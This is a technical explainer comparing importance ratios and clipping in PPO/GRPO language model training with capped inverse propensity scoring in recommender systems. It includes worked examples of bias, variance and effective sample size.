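# Importance ratios and clipping in PPO-style language model training compared with capped inverse propensity scoring

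## The importance weight and the two settings that use it

Importance weighting is a statistical method for learning about one probability distribution from samples of another. A sample's weight is above one if the sample is more likely under the distribution being studied than under the one it came from, and below one if it is less likely. Recommender systems need the method because they learn from records of what earlier versions showed to people. Reinforcement learning for large language models needs it because the text a model trains on usually comes from a slightly different copy of that model.

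In both fields, the raw weights can grow too large to be useful, so practitioners limit them. Recommender researchers mostly cap the weight inside an estimator called inverse propensity scoring. Language model developers mostly use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or its relative Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose training objectives include an operation called clipping. The two methods start from the same ratio and often go by the same names, so they are easy to confuse.

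### Learning from another policy's choices

A policy assigns a probability to every possible output, given a context. The *target policy*, written π, is the one being trained or evaluated. The *behaviour policy*, written μ, is the one that produced the data; recommender papers usually call it the logging policy. Training or evaluating π is difficult because the data contain a reward only for the output that μ produced. For example, if the system showed a user one film, nobody knows whether she would have clicked on another.

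In a recommender, the context is what the system knows about the user and the page, the output, or action, is an item, and the reward is a click or some viewing time. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) describes the log as rows of four entries: context, action, reward, and the *propensity*, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. Once recorded, the log stays fixed. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) studies an offline setting in which the learner gets no further contact with users and has to reason about choices that the old system rarely or never made. Advertising has the same structure. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses the Bing search engine's ad placement system to show how to predict the effect of a change before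 making it.

For a language model, the context is a prompt and the output is a response, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward is a score, either from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. A response sampled for training is called a *rollout*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser changes the network's weights. Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling a new one. The first step changes the model, so from the second step on it is learning from the output of an earlier version of itself, μ.

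### The identity behind inverse propensity scoring

Take one context x, and let r(x, y) be the expected reward of output y. The value of the target policy is the average reward its outputs would earn. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y|x) turns this into an average over outputs of the behaviour policy:

V(π) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

= Σ μ(y|x) · [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] · r(x, y) = E_μ[w · r]

The sums run over all outputs y, and E_μ means the average over outputs drawn from μ. The bracketed fraction is the *importance weight* w, also called the importance ratio. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) estimates the average on the right from the log by multiplying each logged reward by its weight, adding the results, and dividing by the number of rows.

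Suppose a site has two items. The old policy shows A nine times out of ten, so μ = (0.9, 0.1), and the new one would do the reverse, π = (0.1, 0.9). Users click on A in 20% of showings and on B in 60%, though the site does not know these rates. A typical log of 100 showings looks like this:

| Item | μ | π | Weight w | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 90 | 18 | 2 |
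| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 54 |

The IPS estimate is (2 + 54) / 100 = 0.56, which equals the true value of the new policy, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6. The raw click rate in the log, 0.24, is the value of the old policy and a poor estimate of the new policy's value.

The identity requires only that μ give some probability to everything π might choose, a condition Aouali calls common support. If the old policy had never shown B, no row would have had B's weight, and the estimate would have been near 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, no matter how long the log was.

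### Bias, variance and effective sample size

An estimator has *bias* if its average over many possible logs differs from the true value. Its *variance* measures how widely the estimate spreads from one log to the next. IPS has no bias when the support condition holds, but its variance can be high. In the example, one extra click on B moves the estimate by 0.09, while an extra click on A moves it by about 0.001. Over repeated logs of 100 rows, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the site had run the new policy for 100 showings and counted clicks, the standard deviation would have been about 0.05.

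*Effective sample size* (ESS) puts the loss into a single number, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The ESS equals the number of rows when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For the log above, the weights sum to 100 and their squares to about 811, so the ESS is about 12. This is a rough guide because the formula doesn't include the rewards. Based on the standard deviations just given, plain IPS on the 100 rows is only about as precise as five fresh showings would be.

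Two items and a ninefold weight already produce this much variance, and catalogues with millions of items or responses with thousands of tokens can produce far larger weights. Most remedies therefore change the weights on purpose, introducing some bias to reduce the variance (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024, *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*).

### How the weight enters training

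To improve a policy rather than judge it, one needs to know which way to move its parameters θ. The *policy gradient* gives that direction. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the value is again an average over the policy's own outputs, and the same multiplication and division by μ makes it usable on old data:

∇V(π) = E_π[r · ∇ log π(y|x)] = E_μ[w · r · ∇ log π(y|x)]

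The factor ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes output y more likely. The reward determines how far to move in that direction, and the weight corrects for how often μ produced y. Differentiating the IPS estimate gives the same expression, because w depends on θ through its numerator, so following the weighted gradient is gradient ascent on the IPS estimate.

Leaving the weight out can reverse the direction of learning. If the two-item policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of showing B, then at π = (0.1, 0.9) the derivative of log π with respect to that parameter is +0.1 for B and −0.9 for A. With weights, the 24 clicks in the log give an average gradient of (54 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9) / 100 = +0.036, which moves the policy towards the better item. Without weights, the average gradient is (6 × 0.1 − 18 × 0.9) / 100 = −0.156, towards the worse one. Training on that log without weights would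 settle at showing A three times out of four, because 18 of the 24 recorded clicks belong to A.

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version of this test before deploying the method at YouTube. Their simulation had ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, and a behaviour policy that favoured the worst ones. Without the weights, training converges to a policy that chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its probability under the behaviour policy, which here gives the best and worst items the same share, about 4.5%. With the weights, training converged on the best item.

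Language model training usually replaces the reward with an *advantage*, which is how much better an output or token did than some baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. As Lambert explains, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output makes the gradient less noisy and leaves its expected value unchanged, as long as the data come from the current policy. After the subtraction, about half of the training signal can be negative, whereas a click is never negative. PPO's clipping rule treats positive and negative advantages differently, but a cap on the weight ignores the sign.

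### A response as one action or many

Recommending an item is a single action, but a language model's response can be treated as either one action or a sequence of actions, one per token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes both views. At the completion level, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. This is a *contextual bandit*, the standard model of a recommender, in which the system takes one action per context and then receives a reward. At the token level, each partial response is a state, the next token is the action, and the reward arrives only at the end.

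*RL in Name Only* (2025) argues that the second view adds little for ordinary question answering. The result of appending a token is certain and the only reward comes at the end, so generating a response is equivalent to pulling one arm of a bandit with an enormous number of arms. This holds for a single turn, but when a model uses tools or converses over several turns, the environment responds between turns, so *SeeUPO* (2026) treats each complete turn as one action in a longer decision process.

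When the data come from the current policy, the sequence-level and token-level views give the same basic gradient, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* points this out. With older data, the two views use different ratios. The *sequence-level ratio* is the product of the ratios of all the tokens, and the importance sampling identity above holds for it exactly. The *token-level ratio* concerns one token given its prefix. If three tokens have ratios 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the sequence-level approach weights the whole response by 1.62, while the token-level approach weights each token by its own ratio. PPO and GRPO in their usual form use token-level ratios, which don't correct for the fact that the prefixes still occur as often as μ produced them.

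A similar choice arises when a recommender is trained to optimise a whole visit rather than a click. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies ratios over successive steps of a session. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio of the current recommendation, accepting a small bias to reduce variance, much as token-level training does.

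### Clipping, capping and masking

The literature has no standard names for the ways of limiting a weight. Hong and colleagues replace w with the smaller of w and a constant M, and call M a clipping parameter. Chen and colleagues call the same operation weight capping, and Lambert calls it truncation. Aouali and colleagues use the label "Clip" for a lower limit on the propensity in the denominator. PPO's clipping is a different operation again. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) sort correction methods by whether they "clip" or "drop" what falls outside the permitted range, in a table that Lambert adapts. The table lists PPO under "drop".

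One name per operation avoids the muddle. The third column shows what each does to item B's weight of 9.

| Operation | What it does | Effect on w = 9 | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max capping | Replaces any weight above a bound c by c | 5, with c = 5 | Clipping, truncation |
| Zero capping | Sets any weight above c to zero, so that the sample drops out | 0, with c = 5 | Masking, dropping |
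| Propensity floor | Raises any propensity below a threshold to that threshold before dividing | 4.5, with a threshold of 0.2 | Clipping |
| Ratio clipping | Stops the gradient once the ratio has passed a fixed range in the direction the advantage favours | With a range of 0.8 to 1.2: no gradient if the advantage is positive, the full 9 if it is negative | PPO clipping |

*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) multiplies the policy gradient by a weight capped at a maximum value and treats that weight as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. *Self-normalisation* divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of samples.

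### Propensities, age of the data and size of the step

The denominator of the weight is harder to get in a recommender than in the textbook case, where the log includes it. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues could not record propensities because the data came from several recommenders, many of them outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in a given situation. They trained a second output layer of the network to estimate the probability that the mixture of old systems would show an item, and divided by that estimate. Errors in the estimate carry over into the weight and do the most harm when the estimated probability is small.

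A language model's software can record the exact probability of every token it samples. The denominator of the importance weight is still somewhat uncertain, because one program (the *sampler*) generates rollouts and another (the *trainer*) computes gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, because they differ in numerical precision and order of operations. The paper splits the importance weight into two ratios. Suppose the sampler assigned a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer assigns it 0.48 with the same weights, and after some updates the trainer assigns it 0.60. The *mismatch ratio* is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96, the *update ratio* is 0.60 / 0.48 = 1.25, and their product, 1.2, is the full importance weight. PPO normally clips only the update ratio.

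The two settings also differ in the age of their data. YouTube's system gathered data in cycles of several hours and computed many updates before a new version went live. It also learned from the data of other recommenders with drastically different policies. Chen and colleagues considered methods that keep each new policy close to the last, the family to which PPO belongs. They judged them unsuitable because catalogues and tastes change fast, so the policy has to change substantially, while feedback arrives slowly. Large weights are to be expected under these conditions. In the standard PPO loop, the update ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step on each batch and can change only over the few steps that follow. Lambert notes that the clipping logic can be removed if each batch is used for a single step.

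That contrast has weakened as developers run sampling and training at the same time to keep their processors busy. A *stale rollout* comes from weights older than the ones being updated, and in coding tasks some rollouts take minutes while others take hours or days. Marek and Ryabinin point out that different parts of a single response can come from different checkpoints, which gives the response more than one behaviour policy.

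## Why importance weights explode when there are very many outputs

With weights of 1/9 and 9, a log of 100 showings was about as informative as 12 showings under the new policy. The size of this loss for a whole catalogue, a ranked list or a page of text depends on the average squared weight under the behaviour policy. This average is called the *second moment* of the weight, and it is exactly related to the distance between the two policies.

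### The second moment and the chi-squared divergence

For one context, the second moment is

E_μ[w²] = Σ μ(y|x) · [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)]² = Σ π(y|x)² / μ(y|x)

The average weight is 1 whenever μ covers everything π might choose, because Σ μ · (π/μ) = Σ π = 1. The variance of the weight is therefore the second moment minus 1. The same variance, written as an average squared distance from 1, is

E_μ[(w − 1)²] = Σ [π(y|x) − μ(y|x)]² / μ(y|x) = χ²(π‖μ)

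The sum in the middle is the *chi-squared divergence* between π and μ. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows fastest where π favours outputs that μ rarely produces. Putting the two lines together gives

E_μ[w²] = 1 + χ²(π‖μ)

The second moment also equals Σ π · w, the average weight of outputs sampled from the target policy. A large value means that the target policy typically produces outputs that the old policy rarely produced.

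The link to effective sample size follows from the formula ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w². In a long log of n rows, Σ w approaches n and Σ w² approaches n times the second moment, so

ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²)

as Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) show in *Importance Sampling*. In the two-item example the second moment is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11, and 100 / 8.11 is the ESS of 12. Agapiou's group also prove an error bound for the self-normalised estimator. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, its mean squared error is at most four times the second moment divided by n. As *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) points out, such a bound is useful only once n is at least 1 + χ².

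Language model developers more often track the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w over the target policy's outputs. The second moment is at least e raised to this divergence. In the two-item example, the KL divergence is 1.76, and e^1.76 is 5.8, which is below the second moment of 8.11 just computed. So if the KL divergence rises steadily during training, the second moment rises at least exponentially.

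### Where the number of outputs comes in

The number of possible outputs does not appear in any of these formulas. If π and μ are identical, the second moment is 1 whether there are two outputs or a trillion. Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a small simulation in *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They raised the number of actions from 50 to 1,000 but kept the log at 1,000 rows, so the average number of rows per action fell from 20 to one. The target policy was uniform and the logging policy's probabilities varied randomly around uniform, so adding actions widened the gap between the policies only slowly. The mean squared error of IPS stayed between 0.61 and 0.71, while that of a regression model that predicted each action's reward separately rose from 0.64 to 62.3 as the data per action fell.

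The number of outputs matters because probabilities must sum to one. An old policy that covers a million items must give most of them a probability of around one in a million or less. If the new policy then concentrates on one of those items, that item's weight is huge because its denominator, the old policy's probability, is tiny. Agapiou and colleagues make a similar point about the common complaint that importance sampling fails in high dimensions, which they call vacuous unless "dimension" is defined precisely.

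### One item from a catalogue

Suppose that the old policy picks uniformly from M items and the new policy always picks the same one. A logged row has weight M if it shows that item, which happens with probability 1/M, and weight 0 otherwise. The second moment of the weight is M² × 1/M = M. A log of 10^9 rows over 10^6 items therefore has an effective sample size of about 10^9 / 10^6 = 1,000, which is roughly the number of rows in which the old policy happened to show the new policy's item. If users click on that item 1% of the time, the estimate of the new policy's click rate is based on about ten clicks and has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

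The effective sample size shrinks less when the new policy is less concentrated. If the new policy spreads its choices evenly over m of the M items, the second moment of the weights is M/m. With m = 1,000, the same billion rows have an effective sample size of one million.

A shorter log would hide the problem. With 1,000 rows and a million items, there is a 99.9% chance that no row shows the chosen item. Every weight is then zero, so the IPS estimate and its sample variance are also zero. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) warns against using the sample variance to judge whether importance sampling has converged. In this extreme example, that check fails because the rows that would reveal the variance are the ones most likely to be missing.

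### The argument that IPS cannot work in production

The position paper *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) uses arithmetic of this kind to argue that IPS is "not viable in production", and recommends simulation instead. Its example has 10^6 + 1 items, 1,000 equally common contexts and a log of 10^9 rows. The logging policy is *epsilon-greedy*, which means that it shows the item estimated to be best 99% of the time and one of the others at random 1% of the time. The best item has a click rate of 2% and the poor ones have 1%.

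Each context then has a million rows, of which 10,000 are exploration. These are spread over a million items, so any given item is unlikely to appear among them, and most of the items that do appear are shown only once. At a click rate of 1%, about 100 exploratory showings end in a click. Each exploratory item had a propensity of 0.01 / 10^6 = 10^−8, so a policy that always picks one of the clicked items gives that row a weight of 10^8. Dividing by the million rows for the context gives an estimated click rate of 100, or 10,000%, when the true rate is 1%. A training procedure that maximises the IPS estimate would therefore replace the best item with one that got a single click by chance.

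The chi-squared identity leads to the same conclusion. If the target policy always picks one exploratory item, the importance weights have a second moment of 10^8, so the million rows for a context have an effective sample size of 0.01.

Capping the weight brings the estimate back into the valid range, but the ranking of items then depends on the chosen cap. With a million rows per context, a cap of 10^6 lowers the estimate for an item clicked once to 100%. That item still ranks above the 2% incumbent with any cap above 20,000 and falls below it with a lower cap, even though the data about the item are the same.

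The argument is limited by the example's assumptions that the target policy can choose any item in any context and that the old policy explores the whole catalogue evenly. If the system explored only a shortlist of 100 plausible items and the new policy had to choose from the same shortlist, each exploratory propensity would be 10^−4, and the billion rows would be equivalent to about 100,000. IPS also counts only exact matches of context and action, so a click on one pair of running shoes doesn't affect its estimate for a similar pair. Aouali and colleagues stress that restricting the form of the policy does not fix this, because reducing the variance would require assuming that similar items earn similar rewards. Estimators that group similar items make that assumption.

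The heading "not viable" is also too strong as a general statement, since YouTube had already deployed weighted training when the paper appeared. Aouali and colleagues know that work but object to its simplifying assumption that only one recommendation on a page has a lasting effect. They compare this to giving a patient several drugs and ignoring all but one when measuring the result. Their numbers do show that IPS cannot search a huge catalogue for neglected items using only a little uniform exploration, but training a policy that mostly recommends items earlier systems showed is easier.

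### Outputs that the old policy never produced

No weight can recover an output to which μ gives zero probability. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out the resulting error exactly. For a given context,

bias of IPS = − Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over outputs y with μ(y|x) = 0

Every unsupported output counts as if its reward were zero. This error is a bias, so capping and other ways of reducing variance do not correct it.

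IPS in effect counts the reward of unseen items as zero, and whether this helps or hurts a policy's estimate depends on how the designer scaled the reward. With clicks, zero is the worst possible outcome, so IPS undervalues policies that choose unseen items. If rewards instead range from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible outcome, and training can push the policy towards items for which the log has no data. Suppose that a policy spends 60% of its choices on unseen items worth −1 each, and that its other choices contribute −0.1 to its value. Its true value is −0.7, but even with an infinite log IPS estimates −0.1, the same as for a policy whose true value is −0.1.

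Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Barring unseen items.** The new policy may choose only what the old one could have shown. This removes the bias, but the system has to evaluate the old policy for every request, and after several rounds of retraining it has to evaluate a whole series of old policies.
- **Predicting the missing rewards.** A separate model fills the gaps, and the estimate is then only as good as the model's extrapolation.
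- **Limiting the probability placed on unseen items.** The log itself gives an estimate of this probability, because the average weight falls short of 1 by exactly that amount. An average of 0.4 over a long log means that π puts 60% of its probability where μ has none.

They found the limit on probability particularly effective and the most convenient to use.

An output that the behaviour policy produces with probability μ(y) is absent from a batch of n samples with probability (1 − μ(y))^n, so a very rare output is hard to tell from an impossible one. If it appears once, it contributes 1 / (n · μ(y)) times its proper share. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how this affects training in a small simulation. Their target policy produced the best responses about 60% of the time, but the behaviour policy produced them only three times in 100,000,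 so a typical weight for such a response was about 20,000. They didn't cap the weights, so the average update was correct. Even so, more than 80% of runs with batches of 16 ended with a reward below 0.9 out of 1, as did 5.5% of runs with batches of 256. Every run that trained on the target policy's own samples reached 0.9, whatever the batch size.

In principle, a language model avoids deficient support because its final layer gives every token a positive probability, although some samplers discard the least likely tokens. In practice, a correct solution that the model would write once in a billion attempts will almost certainly be missing from the batch, like an item that a shop never displayed. But language model training keeps sampling, so as the policy shifts, the next batch covers the outputs that the policy now favors, whereas a recommender's fixed log doesn't change.

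### Ranked lists

Most recommenders fill several positions at once, and researchers call the resulting list a *slate*. The number of ways to choose and order K items from M is

M × (M − 1) × … × (M − K + 1)

There are 6,840 ways to choose and order three items out of 20, and about 6.3 × 10^19 ways for ten out of 100. If the old policy picks uniformly among these ordered lists and the new policy always shows the same one, the second moment of the importance weight equals the number of lists. For ten items out of 100, the chance that a log of a billion rows contains the new policy's list even once is about one in 60 billion. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) describes the variance of IPS on slates as exponential.

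One way to avoid this problem is to weight positions separately. When the old policy fills the slots independently, the *pseudoinverse estimator* from *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) divides by the probability of each item in its own slot rather than the probability of the whole list. Its variance then grows with the total number of slot choices, 10 × 100 = 1,000 in the example. But it assumes that the reward for a list is the sum of contributions from its slots, so it doesn't account for cases where two items compete for the same click.

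The weight for a whole list is the product of the ratios in its slots, so it can vary widely even when the two policies differ only moderately. If both policies fill ten slots independently and the ratio in each slot has a second moment of 1.5, the list's weight has a second moment of 1.5^10, or about 58. A language model's response is like a list with thousands of slots, one for each token.

### Why language model training survives

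With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. Importance weighting would be hopeless if the behaviour policy chose among them uniformly, but in language model training the behaviour policy is normally a recent copy of the target policy. Strings that are extremely unlikely under both policies add almost nothing to the second moment of the weights, Σ π²/μ, and strings that are plausible under both have ratios close to 1. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, the update ratio is 1, so the second moment is also 1 unless there is a mismatch between sampler and trainer.

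*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports how large importance ratios become when the behaviour policy differs substantially from the policy being trained, even though both use the same network. A model attempted problems from the AIME24 mathematics competition, received a written critique of its answer, and tried again. Using the second attempts to improve the model's first attempts requires the ratio between a response's probabilities with and without the critique in the prompt. The average log ratio was 0.13 per token, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.14. Per response it was 142, a factor of more than 10^61. Both attempts had the same set of possible responses, so adding the critique was enough by itself to make whole-response weighting infeasible.

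### How small token gaps compound

Write the sequence-level ratio as W = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T. Given the prefix, each ratio averages 1 under μ. Suppose that its second moment given the prefix is always 1 + δ, where δ is the chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the last token first, and then working backwards one token at a time, gives

E_μ[W²] = (1 + δ) · E_μ[(r₁ · … · r_{T−1})²] = … = (1 + δ)^T

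*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general product, with a different δ at each position, by assuming that the token ratios are independent. The backward argument does not need that assumption when δ is constant.

The table shows the second moment for several lengths. If two tokens each have probability 50% under μ, then δ = 0.001 corresponds to raising one of them to 51.6%, and δ = 0.01 to raising it to 55%.

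| δ per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 2.7 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | about 21,000 | about 4 × 10^34 |

The variance of the weight grows roughly in proportion to length up to about 1/δ tokens, and exponentially far above that. For responses of 8,000 tokens, the maximum in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the average δ per token must therefore be on the order of one part in 10,000 to avoid exponential growth. When most tokens in real text are nearly certain under both policies, the variance is lower than in the table. If only 100 tokens out of 1,000 have δ = 0.01 and the rest have δ = 0, the second moment is 2.7 instead of 21,000.

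The logarithm of W is a sum of many small terms, so for a long response it is roughly normally distributed. With δ = 0.001 and 8,000 tokens, its mean is about −4 and its standard deviation about 2.8. The median weight is therefore e^−4, or about 0.02, although the average is 1. Only about 8% of responses have a weight above 1, and they account for nearly all of the average. In a batch of a few hundred responses, a handful will usually dominate the gradient, while most contribute very little to it.

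The second moment somewhat overstates how many samples such a case needs, because most of it comes from extremely rare and extremely large weights. *The sample size required in importance sampling* proves that the number needed is near e raised to the KL divergence, within a margin that depends on how much log W fluctuates. Here the KL divergence is about 4, which gives roughly 55 samples, but log W fluctuates by 2.8, so the number could be higher or lower by a factor of about 17. Both the second moment and the KL-based estimate grow exponentially with length when the gap per token stays fixed.

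Several teams have run into this growth. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the exact sequence-level gradient as usually intractable because the probabilities of whole responses span such a wide range. The training framework verl caps the logarithm of the weight at 20, and so the weight itself at nearly 500 million, to keep later calculations within the range of 32-bit numbers. Kim and Barke often hit that cap in preliminary runs where hints in the prompt steered the behaviour policy towards correct solutions. Some methods reduce the growth by taking the T-th root of the product, but the result is no longer the exact importance weight.

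Asynchronous training causes the same problem even when the prompt doesn't change. In *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rollouts come from a policy up to k updates old, and a larger k means a larger gap between that policy and the current one at each token. Even when the gap is too small to notice at any one token, a few responses can dominate the update. In the paper's experiments, a falling effective sample size reliably predicted that training would collapse.

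## Capped inverse propensity scoring in recommender systems

A recommender that learns from a fixed log cannot bring its weights down by collecting fresher data, so its designers limit the weights themselves. They do this in three ways, and papers use the name "clipped IPS" for all of them. With sums running over the n rows of the log, the three estimates of a policy's value are

Max capping: (1/n) Σ min(w, c) · r

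Zero capping: (1/n) Σ 1[w < c] · w · r

Propensity floor: (1/n) Σ [π(y|x) / max(μ(y|x), τ)] · r

Here 1[w < c] is 1 when the weight is below the bound c and 0 otherwise, and τ is the threshold of the floor. With c = 5 and τ = 0.2, the log of 100 showings from the two-item example gives these results:

| Estimator | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPS | 1/9 | 9 | 0.56 |
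| Max capping | 1/9 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Zero capping | 1/9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Propensity floor | 1/9 | 4.5 | 0.29 |

The true value is 0.56, so all three limits give underestimates. Zero capping even puts the new policy's estimated value far below the old policy's value of 0.24. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, found that max capping and zero capping gave very similar results on real recommendation logs. The weights above their bound were so much larger than the bound that reducing them to it removed almost all of their size.

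The propensity floor is a max cap whose bound varies with π, because π / max(μ, τ) equals the smaller of w and π/τ. If the target policy always picks the same output, π is 1 for that output, and a floor of τ is equivalent to a cap of 1/τ. If the policy spreads its choices, the floor can shrink weights that were already small. For example, if the new policy shows an item with probability 0.0005 and the old one with probability 0.001, the weight is 0.5. A cap of 100 doesn't change this weight, but a floor of 0.01 lowers it to 0.05.

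### What Bottou and colleagues did

Papers on all three estimators tend to cite Bottou and colleagues. For example, *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) attributes the propensity floor to them. Their Bing paper, however, uses zero capping. It sets the bound R to the fifth largest ratio in the data and gives zero weight to rows with a ratio of R or higher, so five rows drop out unless there are ties. The method's theory requires choosing R before looking at the data. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that they do not strictly follow this rule, but report very consistent results in practice.

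They gave up those rows in order to get usable confidence intervals. Write w̄ for the weight after zero capping, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and M. The average of w̄ under the behaviour policy, W̄, is the probability that the target policy picks an output whose weight is below the bound. With the remaining probability, 1 − W̄, it picks outputs that the estimator ignores, and these earn between 0 and M each. Therefore

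E_μ[w̄ · r] ≤ V(π) ≤ E_μ[w̄ · r] + M · (1 − W̄)

This range, widened slightly for the sampling error in W̄, is the *inner confidence interval*. The *outer confidence interval* covers the sampling error in the capped estimate. Standard formulas estimate this error well because no weight exceeds R. Adding the two intervals gives an interval for the true value. It remains valid when the old policy never produced some outputs, because those outputs count towards 1 − W̄.

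If the outer interval is wide, the log is too short and the site should keep collecting data in the same way. If the inner interval is wide, the old policy rarely chose what the new one would choose, so the site has to change how it explores. In the two-item log with a bound of 5, the capped estimate is 0.02 and W̄ is 0.1, so the value could lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.92. A log a thousand times longer would not narrow that range. Max capping at the same bound would narrow it to between 0.32 and 0.72, because B keeps part of its weight.

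Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing's mainline reserves, the minimum scores that an advertisement needs to appear above the search results instead of beside them. For five weeks, they multiplied the reserves on each page view by a random number with a mean of 1, which lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They reweighted the resulting 22 million pages to estimate advertisements, clicks and revenue per page under higher or lower reserves. The estimates closely matched the results from a second group of page views with reserves about 18% lower. The inner intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range that the random multipliers covered. The randomisation slightly raised the number of advertisements per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

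The Bing result does not carry over to choosing among millions of items, because the randomised action was a single number. The multipliers followed a log-normal distribution with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.3, so lowering the reserves by 18% gives weights with a second moment of e^((ln 0.82)² / 0.3²), or about 1.55. The 22 million pages therefore gave an effective sample size of about 14 million.

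### Ionides and a cap that grows with the data

Max capping has a separate source in statistics, *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008), which replaces each weight w with the smaller of w and a bound c_n that depends on the number of samples n. The paper is about simulation, where one draws samples from a convenient distribution instead of the intended one, and its main example is a model of cholera epidemics.

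The bound controls the variance in a simple way. A capped weight is never larger than c_n or than w, so its square is at most c_n · w. Averaging over the samples gives

variance ≤ c_n · E_π[r²] / n

The bias goes to zero as the cap c_n grows without limit. Both errors therefore go to zero if c_n grows without limit but more slowly than n, even when the uncapped estimate has infinite variance. Ionides recommends the square root of n as a good general choice for the cap.

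For the log of 100 showings, this rule gives a cap of 10, which would leave B's weight of 9 unchanged. It is less clear how to apply the rule to large catalogues. In the epsilon-greedy example with 1,000 contexts and a billion rows, an exploratory item with a single click overtakes the incumbent if the cap is above 20,000. A cap equal to the square root of the whole log's length, about 32,000, would therefore put that item ahead, but a cap equal to the square root of the million rows for its context, 1,000, would not. Ionides's result concerns how fast the cap should grow, so it doesn't determine the cap for a log of fixed size.

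He also suggests choosing the cap from the data by estimating the squared bias and the variance for each candidate and taking the one with the smallest sum. In a toy example with two normal distributions, both this method and the square root came close to the best possible cap. However, the bias estimate uses the observed weights above the cap. If a log contains no rows with very large weights because the old policy hardly ever produced such outputs, the method underestimates the bias.

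He also found, counterintuitively, that the best cap is higher when the weights have a heavier tail, because more of the target policy's probability then lies in the tail and capping it adds more bias. Recommender teams usually use a fixed cap, such as 100 at Criteo or about 20 at YouTube, so the bias of their estimates does not shrink as the log grows.

### Why a cap underestimates, and which policies it hurts

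Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, write out the bias of max capping. Only rows with a weight above c contribute to it:

bias = E_μ[min(w, c) · r] − E_μ[w · r]

= −E_μ[1[w > c] · (w − c) · r]

= −E_π[1[w > c] · (1 − c/w) · r]

The last step uses the importance sampling identity. When rewards are non-negative, the last line cannot be positive, so neither can the bias. For an output with a weight of 1,000, a cap of 100 keeps a tenth of the reward, while zero capping discards all of it. A propensity floor of τ keeps a share μ/τ of the reward for outputs whose propensity μ is below τ.

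The size of the bias depends on the policy under evaluation. The production policy has a weight of 1 on every row of its own log, so capping doesn't change its estimate. Capping lowers a new policy's estimate most when the policy favours good outputs that the old system rarely showed. Gilotte and colleagues point out that the bias is small only if the new policy does badly on the choices it makes more often than the old one, but engineers build a new policy because they expect it to do well on those choices.

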